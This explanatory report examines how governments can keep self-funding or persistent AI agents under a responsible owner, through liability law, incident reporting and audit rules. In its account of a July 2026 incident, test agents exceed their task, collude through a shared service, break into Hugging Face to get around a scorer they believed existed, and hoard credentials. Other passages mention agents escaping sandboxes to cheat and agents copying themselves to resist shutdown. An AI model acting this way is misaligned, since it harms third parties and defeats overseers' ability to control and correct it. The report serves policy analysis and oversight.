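# How governments can keep independent AI systems under an owner's control

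## What it means for an AI system to become independent of its owner

Ordinarily, people or companies train an AI system and pay for the computers it runs on, and anyone it harms can look for someone to sue. Researchers and lawmakers have started to ask what a government could do about a system that acts against its owner's wishes, earns the money for its own upkeep, or keeps running after the person who launched it has gone.

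An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as code, browsers and accounts, as well as producing text. Every agent runs on a model, which consists of weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task. A system's owner, usually its developer, is the person or company that has legal rights over it and must answer for it. The operator is whoever runs the system day to day. A shop that sets up a customer-service agent on a developer's model operates that agent without owning the model.

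### Three kinds of independence

An AI system is independent to the extent that it can keep acting without its owner's direction, without its owner's money, or without its owner's consent. A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

An AI agent can be independent of its owner in three ways. It can act without permission, as a coding agent does when it deletes a database its user told it to leave alone, even if it runs on its owner's computers at its owner's expense. It can earn money and use it to pay for its own computing, though such an agent might still do exactly what its developer hoped. It can also have no person who is legally responsible for it.

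That last condition is mostly a practical one. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that legal systems do not treat AI software as a legal actor and usually place liability on developers, deployers or operators. In law, then, somebody is nearly always liable. In practice, there may be nobody to hold liable if the developer released the system anonymously or has disappeared, or if the system has copied and altered itself so many times that nobody can trace a harmful act to a particular human decision. Proposals to give such systems legal personhood, the capacity to hold property and be sued in one's own name, respond to this problem.

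### Four properties and four levels

Qu and her or his co-authors, at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in March 2026 about agents that fund and sustain their own operation without a human sponsor. They call these self-sovereign agents and define them by four properties:

- **Operational independence.** The system can carry out tasks, run programs and use services with no human overseeing it in real time.
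- **Resource autonomy.** It can acquire and spend enough money, computing credit or paid services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence.** It can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability.** It can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

Under this definition, a system can be independent without having its own goals. The paper covers only agents whose developer fixes the top-level objective, such as earning revenue or staying in operation, while the agent changes only how it pursues that objective. It also assumes that the underlying models are not self-conscious.

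An agent can also meet the definition while someone owns it. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money once an agent has made copies of itself. Each copy could keep all it earns, all copies could share one wallet with the developer, or each copy could keep a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, presumably because developers want the income. If they are right, the earliest self-funding agents will have a human beneficiary whom a government can look for.

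The paper divides the path to full self-sovereignty into four levels. For a government's purposes, the levels differ in who can still shut the system down.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who can still end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tool-assisted | Multi-step work, using a sponsor's accounts, computers and money | The sponsor, by stopping the process or revoking credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend its own funds, and cover its own costs | Whoever controls the host or account it runs on, whatever its balance |
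| 3. Persistent | Start copies elsewhere and pass them its keys, policies and memory | No single host; several acting together, if they remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrite its strategies, tools and code in response to countermeasures | No single company or authority, and a method that works once may fail the next time |

The large step is from level 2 to level 3. A level 2 agent may be rich, but it still runs on a provider's machine, which the provider can switch off. Stopping a level 3 agent means stopping a whole lineage of copies, which can survive the loss of any one of them. If the copies share a wallet, however, the developer can still hinder them by emptying it.

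An agent also need not reach the levels in the order shown in the table. That order is based on the assumption that an agent pays for new computers, and so must earn money before it can spread. An agent able to break into other people's machines could take the computing power instead, and so reach persistence without ever earning enough to cover its expenses.

### Rogue and self-sovereign

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes self-sovereign agents from rogue ones. A self-sovereign agent sustains itself, while a rogue agent acts against the intentions of its owner or operator, wherever it runs. An agent can be either, both or neither.

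An ordinary assistant that sorts a company's email on the company's account is neither rogue nor self-sovereign. An agent that takes freelance jobs online, pays for its own server and obeys the law would be self-sovereign but not rogue. Ball suspects that competition among agents would push the pay for such work down to subsistence. If the same agent turned to fraud because it paid better, it would be both self-sovereign and rogue. Qu and colleagues consider this likely enough to worry about, since an agent that optimises for steady revenue may move toward illegal work its developer never planned. An agent can also be rogue while depending entirely on its owner's computers, and this has already happened.

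An agent that someone releases to steal is doing what its maker intended, so strictly it is a criminal instrument rather than a rogue. Ball uses the term more loosely, calling ownerless agents rogue if they break the law. He also takes self-sovereignty to mean more than the paper does. He defines operational independence as an agent's ability to decide what it wants to do, and he describes self-sovereign agents as having no human owner. Under the paper's narrower definition, an agent can cover its own costs and still have an owner who collects the profits.

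### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over several days. No human had approved the intrusion or knew of it. The fullest accounts are two reports dated August 26. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, written by two of its staff and one researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

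The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments without direct internet access, and intended them to work in isolation from one another. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken in the required way.

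OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the runs that began on July 8. About 1,200 of them found one another through a shared internal software service and turned it into a message board. By July 13 they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

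Agents reached the public internet on July 8 and later found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, gained administrator access to parts of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from initial access to administrator access across several of the company's computing clusters in less than 13 hours.

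OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement on July 21, said the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions, and its August report still describes the episode as a search for answers. METR's researchers, who had about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, think the agents were looking for information about the automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct proof for any task, but in their recorded reasoning they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a proof obtained by the wrong route. METR's reading fits the facts better, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there were no legitimate solutions to steal. The agents attacked another company to get around the transcript check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built.

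The agents acted against their owner's intentions, but in conditions that made this unusually likely. Their instructions limited them to one specified weakness in one target, and METR found that they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical before they joined it. One objection to calling this "rogue" is that OpenAI had set hacking tasks, removed the safeguards and handed out impossible problems. These conditions did affect the agents' behaviour. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from the set that no model had solved, and in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents attacked out-of-scope infrastructure less than a hundredth as often under the instructions and software the company uses in its products.

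#### Who stopped it, and how long attribution took

Hugging Face's security staff, using AI agents of their own, detected the intrusion and cut off the attackers' access on July 13. They did not know whose agents had carried it out. When the company announced the break-in on July 16, it blamed an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model, and it later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

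OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm about agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's internal infrastructure. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls the discovery of the credentials his favourite detail because it is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

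Tracing the agents to a company took four days from Hugging Face's announcement and seven from when it shut them out. During that week, nobody could have told a government which company to call. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems interrupt running machinery, adds that stopping the agents depended on a private firm's own defences, not on any law written for AI.

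OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time, and it had reasons to. On June 27, after an alert, its staff found agents using the shared service as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that service. They rebuilt it, closed the weaknesses they knew of, and resumed cyber testing on July 7. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

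Even after July 20, OpenAI needed time to stop the models. By July 23, it had shut down the model family's known workloads and locked the weights. On July 29, it shut down one more version, which it had since found still running at low traffic. It took ten days from the alarm to shut down the last known copy, even though OpenAI had undisputed possession of every machine involved.

#### Why the weights stayed where they were

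The agents sent commands across the internet and brought data back, but Ball writes that the model itself kept running on OpenAI's computers. According to Ball, the agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computing power, and someone could have unplugged the machines as a last resort. OpenAI's report does not state this outright, but it lists credentials, code and datasets among the things the agents moved, and does not list a copy of the weights.

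The agents most likely didn't copy themselves elsewhere because a copy wouldn't have helped them get a passing score on a test that was running inside OpenAI. Lack of opportunity explains less, because the agents had taken over a computing environment that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud provider. They used it to relay traffic and run code, but never to host the model. METR also saw agents run experiments to get results the others could use, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own chances at the task. A system focused on its own survival would be unlikely to do this.

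This explanation relies on METR's account of motives, which is less certain than its counts of agents and messages. The team had six days on OpenAI's premises and studied almost nothing outside the week of July 7 to 13. Because the transcripts were so long, AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading. METR says it could not rule out that these agents misled the team.

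Other companies have had test incidents too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites METR as saying that Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. It also mentions dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, which METR collected in its Frontier Risk Report.

### Whether any system has sustained itself without an owner

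It is therefore well documented that AI systems act without permission, but not that they support themselves without an owner. Qu and colleagues found only partial cases of this in March 2026, and Ball, writing after the July incident, names no complete case. He writes that today's most capable systems may already have the necessary abilities, and he predicts that truly sovereign agents will exist "sooner or later".

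The nearest examples come from cryptocurrency. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun is a project in which agents with wallets reproduce and compete. Qu and colleagues judge such systems limited both economically and in their ability to adapt, because most depend on a single source of income, typically issuing joke currencies known as meme coins, and a change in one platform's rules could end it. Their other evidence that agents can earn money is even weaker. It includes a developer's report on LinkedIn that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week.

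Benchmarks suggest that agents can earn more than they cost on some kinds of task, but most benchmarks test one isolated job at a time. To stay solvent for months, an agent would have to keep finding jobs, get past identity checks and bans on automated accounts, and resist people who try to trick it into sending them its money. Nobody has yet published a test that combines all of these.

The gap may close anyway. Qu and colleagues argue that developers do have a reason to build agents they cannot control, because an agent tied to no single platform is harder for any platform to suspend, which makes its income safer. Some developers may not care about income. Ball says he has met people, some of them well funded, who told him they intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents, as performance art or because they refuse to believe that computation can be dangerous. He does not name them,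 so the claim is hard to assess, but such a release would not require an agent to escape or go rogue. He also argues that an agent could hold on to money, computing power and copies of itself without being conscious or wanting to live, because losing them would hinder almost any long-running objective. The evidence from the July agents is mixed, since they hoarded credentials and access for days but let their own runs end.

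Large models are expensive to run compared with other software, so any independent agent must keep finding computing power and a way to pay for it. Ball considers this the only limit intrinsic to the technology, and expects that human institutions will have to provide most of the others.

### Where a government can act

A government can act on an AI system through its owner, by imposing duties on the owner, ordering it to stop the system, or taking the system over. In July 2026 this would have been enough once somebody knew that the owner was OpenAI, because OpenAI held the weights and the machines. Acting through the owner becomes less effective as the system pays more of its own costs and spreads to computers the owner does not control.

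Governments can also act through infrastructure. An agent without a sponsor still needs hosting, network connections and payments. Each of these is a control point, a service that the agent needs and that a government can pressure. Qu and colleagues concede that such pressure can make self-sovereign agents rarer, but they doubt it can prevent them altogether.

The law can also decide whether a system without an owner may hold property or make contracts, whether it must register, and who is responsible when it does harm. And a government can try to influence the system directly with threats or offers, but this works only if the system has goals that these can affect.

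## Why governments want systems to have a responsible owner

A government can want AI systems to have owners even if it doesn't think AI is especially dangerous, because somebody has to pay for damage, receive court papers and file tax returns. Its interests in military power and winning elections are less clearly reasons for private ownership, and can be reasons for the state to run a system itself.

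### What an owner provides

When an AI system causes harm, a court can award compensation, order the conduct to stop or require an audit. Qu and colleagues point out that these remedies may need a stable target that can hold assets and bear duties. A company is such a target. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability suit brought after a teenager's suicide to proceed against the developers of a chatbot. If the defendant were an AI agent that nobody owned, there could be no one to pay the family compensation even if they won.

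An owner who expects to pay for damage also has a reason to prevent it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, told AI companies in September 2026 that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, according to KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Someone who releases an agent anonymously has no such exposure.

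An owner also gives officials someone to order. In June 2026, the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The ban relied on export-control law because the country had no AI-specific safety law, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The ban could work because Anthropic controlled access to the models and had a business to lose by disobeying.

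*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper about agents that outlive the people who launched them, describes what happens without such a company. An agent can run and create its own secret keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read. Responsibility then spreads across the model provider, the hardware maker, the computing network and the holders of the agent's cryptocurrency tokens. According to the paper, none of them can see inside the agent or stop it. That is probably too strong, since whoever has the machine can unplug it, but an agent with money and a backup could rent another machine.

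Governments also need an owner to tax. An agent that keeps its earnings in a cryptocurrency wallet has no registered office or payroll, so a tax authority would have to collect from its customers or suppliers. Plans to help displaced workers also depend on having an owner to collect from. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of bills and proposals, describes a fund that Senator Mark Warner wants to finance with revenue linked to the depreciation of AI data centres. The fund would pay for retraining and for grants to employers who keep their staff. Only a company that owns data centres and keeps accounts can supply that revenue.

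Giving agents an owner does less to protect the jobs themselves. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to push down pay for remote software work because they can run continuously and copy themselves cheaply, but a company's own agents can do the same. Agents may also become employers. A platform called RentaHuman already lets them hire people for physical tasks. If an ownerless agent failed to pay those people, a labour inspector would have no owner to pursue.

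States also claim a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. A system that can break into power grids or military networks and that nobody controls would be a means of coercion outside that monopoly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned on September 12 that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. No swarm has come close to doing this.

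Private ownership only partly satisfies this interest, because the owner then holds the means of coercion. Goldstein argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that the leading AI companies increasingly rival nation-states in influence. He notes that US forces used AI for intelligence analysis and target identification in the war with Iran. Influence is not armed force, and Goldstein does not accuse any company of coercing a state. Still, a defence ministry that relies on a private model has reason to want power over the model's owner. This concern is also relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

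Governments also want an advantage over rival states. President Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His June executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, commits the United States to "global AI dominance" and to collaboration with the private sector. A domestic owner can sell a system to the armed forces, keep it from a rival and guard its weights against theft. A system without an owner might work for anyone who can pay or trick it.

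### What voters asked for in November 2026

Elected officials also have to consider whom voters will blame. In the midterm elections of November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Two months earlier, 64 percent of Americans in an AP-NORC poll had said AI was developing "too fast". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) adds that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

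NBC's exit poll question combined AI with data centres, and much of the anger was about the data centres, so it would be easy to read too much into the result. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by a team of survey researchers, reports that voters approved 40 of 41 local measures restricting data centres or related construction. In the team's August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed having a data centre in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry.

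Other polls had similar results. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue, although most voters thought AI did more harm than good. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin before the election, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

Voters also disagree about who should be in charge. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, men and voters over 65 preferred that Congress take control of AI development, while women and younger voters wanted the industry to monitor itself. Most Americans doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that they have also become less likely to trust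 businesses to use it responsibly. A politician who promises to keep somebody in control of AI can expect support, but the polls don't show that voters broadly want a state takeover.

### Owner, government or nobody

The table compares these interests across three possible outcomes. Its entries are inferences from the incentives above, because no government has yet taken over a leading AI developer.

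| Interest | Owner keeps control | Government takes control | Nobody controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability for harm | Victims can sue a company with assets | Victims must sue the state, which may be immune | Victims may have nobody to collect from |
| A place to serve an order | The owner, if it obeys and can still reach the system | No outside order needed, if officials can operate the system | Only hosts, networks and payment firms |
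| Tax and employment | A company pays tax and can help fund retraining | The state keeps the revenue and bears the costs | Income is hard to tax and labour law hard to enforce |
| Monopoly on force | Depends on a private firm's obedience | Strongest position for the state | Lost, if the system can do serious damage |
| Advantage over rival states | Competition may speed development; the firm may sell abroad | Exclusive use, perhaps with slower development | Rivals may be able to use the system too |
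| Voters' demands | Acceptable to voters who trust companies | Acceptable to voters who trust the government | Conflicts with the demand for human control |

Taking over a system has its clearest advantage over leaving it with a private owner when a government wants to protect its monopoly on force. The government also no longer has to persuade a company to obey an order. For competition with rivals, the choice depends on whether the government values exclusive use of today's system more than faster development of the next one. Private ownership is better for liability and tax, because a government that runs a system has to pay its bills and becomes the defendant when the system causes harm. In the United States, people can generally sue the federal government only where it has consented to be sued.

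A government preoccupied with fraud, defective products and unpaid taxes would therefore prefer an owner, while one preparing for war or a mass cyberattack has more reason to take over. A government can also get some of the benefits of a takeover by asking for access. The June order led to a voluntary framework that gives the federal government priority access to the most capable (frontier) models. The government kept the framework confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it.

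### Reasons to leave the owner alone

Any duty can slow owners down, and governments worry that foreign competitors will then overtake them. A draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days with new models before their release. Trump was due to sign it in late May but delayed after objections from industry and from Sacks, according to a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Under the signed order, the government asks for a month, and the headline of Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reflects the change.

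Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Two weeks later Trump promised to "never stifle" AI, as Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports. China's government has also rejected a slowdown, so each side can cite the other as its reason. But the administration does not always put the race first. By May 11, its Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, although none had shipped by then.

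Governments also depend on what owners know. Sacks conceded this when he told AI companies to slow down on their own if they were worried: "I don't see what you see in the lab." Goldstein argues that only the AI companies can contain the risks they create. He puts the number of AI safety researchers worldwide at about 1,100, so a government could not easily hire a second team. A state that seized a developer would need the developer's staff to stay. Even OpenAI needed ten days to shut down the models behind the July attack, and officials unfamiliar with its systems would probably have taken longer.

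#### The White House accord

Both incentives help explain the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment and make sure the models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks whether those controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and must make sure problems are fixed.

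The accord makes it easier to say who inside a company should have known about a problem, but it gives the government no new power over that person. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The government appoints no auditor, and the text sets no common testing method. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and the one-page text leaves room for later laws or regulations.

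### The incentive to shelter a system

A government might protect a system that another country wants stopped. In a hypothetical case, an agent's developer has disappeared, and the agent rents servers in one country while stealing from companies in another. The first country's data centres earn rent, and its intelligence service might learn something from the stolen files. Officials there could refuse or delay a request to shut the agent down.

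A government's unwillingness to restrain its own firms is the closest real behaviour to protecting a runaway system from a foreign government's attempt to stop it, though the two are still some way apart. Asked in September about cooperation with China, Trump said he "didn't want to do anything, because we're leading".

Sheltering a system that nobody controls would also be dangerous for the host country. The system might turn on its host, and the country it was stealing from could retaliate. If the host learned to steer the system reliably, it would effectively become the operator, and other states would blame it for the thefts. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Either country could use it to ask the other to shut a system down, but the channel would not oblige the other to comply.

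### What the incoming majority plans

Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, and their plans so far would mostly make owners responsible for their systems. Several proposals have Republican support. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want people to be able to sue developers and operators when AI agents hack into systems. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. These bills would leave AI privately owned. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further and ban superintelligence, which his bill defines partly by a system's ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down.

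Passing any of this will be hard. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted in favour. AP found no consensus on the core of a bill, or on whether federal rules should override state rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte.

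Investigations will probably come first because they don't need the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about how many subpoenas there would be. Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they will look at how AI companies disclose safety incidents, among other things. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus that also plans to assess the causes of incidents when systems malfunction.

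### Whether the alarm serves the large companies

Sceptics suspect that talk of runaway systems mainly benefits the companies that already lead the field. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that an early leader seeks rules that newer rivals will struggle to meet. He also thought the companies wanted to slow down partly to limit their liability. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus is weak evidence for the sceptics' view. Basu reports that it sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies are supposed to disclose risks in a prospectus.

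Trump, by contrast, calls the danger "a hoax" and says that strong regulation would bankrupt the leading companies. The same rules could hardly both bankrupt these companies and protect them from competition, and Sacks's claim that they would protect them is more plausible.

However, a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the July break-in, so OpenAI did not invent the incident to sell its models. Academic computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, give similar warnings. Caution has also set back OpenAI's own business, since it halted the rollout of a new model in September and postponed its share sale. Some people who play down the risk also have money at stake. Jensen Huang, who considers it overblown, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

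Even if the danger is real, the rules could favour incumbents. Under the September accord, which Sacks welcomed as the companies "accepting responsibility", participants will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If Congress later writes those standards into law, newer developers will have to follow rules drafted by their largest competitors.

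## Laws that make the owner answer for what the system does

Liability gives an owner a financial reason to prevent harm. A developer can weigh the price of a monitoring tool or a tighter sandbox against the damages it might otherwise have to pay, so officials do not have to know which precaution is right. This works only if a victim can find the owner, win the case and collect the money.

### Negligence, defective products and the acts of agents

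Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the damage. American courts often decide whether the defendant fell short by using a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a defendant is careless if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Under the test, a developer benefits from acting on warnings. For example, a plaintiff could use the alerts OpenAI received before the attack on Hugging Face to argue that worse harm was foreseeable. But evidence is hard to get, because the transcripts, alerts and internal messages that would prove carelessness belong to the developer, and a victim may not know they exist.

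Product liability removes part of this burden, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. American courts have not resolved whether software counts as a product. A higher court could have answered the question in the Florida chatbot case, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Calling software a product would also help plaintiffs less than it seems to, because in design disputes most US courts ask whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost, which is close to the question in a negligence case.

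The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative inside it. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

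Agency law is a third way to hold owners responsible. An employer is generally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, and the law firm Baker McKenzie, in a note to clients, expects US courts to reason about AI agents in a similar way. They would ask what permissions, credentials and instructions the company gave the agent, and how the company presented the agent's authority to others. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 already allows a contract made by an "electronic agent" without human review to be valid, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds.

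Comparing an AI agent to an employee helps victims least when the agent acts outside its assigned task. Employers can often escape liability for what employees do for their own purposes outside their jobs, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test looks rather like such an employee. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the developer was itself negligent in how it trained, confined or monitored the agent.

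### Why computer-crime law fits poorly

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, but it is hard to prosecute when an agent does it. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorization, and a company normally acquires criminal intent through the people who work for it. No employee intended the July attack. Some of the agents recognised that it was out of scope, but an agent is not a person, so its state of mind cannot make anyone guilty.

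The Act's provision on recklessly causing damage still requires that the access itself was intentional, so carelessness alone does not satisfy it. A prosecutor would have a better case if managers learned that their agents were breaking into other people's systems and let them continue, since the company would then find it harder to call the next break-in unintended.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits well when a company designs an agent to enter a system without the system owner's permission. Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes an AI browser agent, for entering password-protected parts of its marketplace through customers' accounts, with the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and for disguising the agent as a human visitor. According to Baker McKenzie, the district court thought Amazon was likely to win under the Act and its Californian counterpart, and ordered Perplexity to keep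 the agent out. That order is on hold during an appeal. Nobody disputed that Perplexity meant its agent to visit Amazon, so the court didn't have to consider an agent that did something its maker didn't expect.

Trump's June executive order has the same limit. It directs the Justice Department to prioritize action against people who use AI agents to access data for a criminal or unlawful purpose, but it doesn't cover a laboratory whose agent steals data without being told to.

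### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada, which had tried to avoid compensating a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The California Legislature has since barred that sort of argument with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which Governor Newsom approved on October 13, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

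The law's operative sentence, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law's definition of AI covers any machine-based system, whatever its level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings.

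In tort law, an independent force that comes between the defendant's conduct and the injury can break the chain of causation, as when a stranger deliberately misuses something the defendant left lying about. In its analysis of the bill, the California Legislature warned that defendants might argue that the AI system was such a force. This defence would have been stronger the more freely the system acted, so a developer could have reduced its risk of liability by supervising the system less.

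The statute creates no new duty and does not make anyone strictly liable. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must still show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. The defendant may bring evidence on causation and foreseeability, and may argue that someone else, such as the operator or the victim, was partly at fault.

Developers could still make some of the barred argument by disputing foreseeability. A developer may not tell the jury that its agent acted on its own, but it may say that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. The two claims are nearly the same when an agent does something very strange, but the second becomes weaker each time a similar incident occurs. After the summer of 2026, a developer would struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen agents leaving a test environment. Mondaq's *California eliminates the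 autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

### Duties to report incidents and accept audits

Lawsuits come after the damage, but several laws now require the largest developers to disclose their precautions beforehand. These disclosures also give a future plaintiff something to hold the developers to.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use only internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of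 internal use. The rules on internal use matter because most of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Read literally, the law might not have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face, since nobody was hurt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

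New York's RAISE Act uses similar thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state makes developers hire an outside auditor. Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits, which could catch a company whose practice falls short of its published framework. But an annual audit would probably still miss a problem that develops within weeks, as OpenAI's did.

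The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can fine a provider for neglecting these duties before anyone has been harmed.

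### An owner who cannot pay

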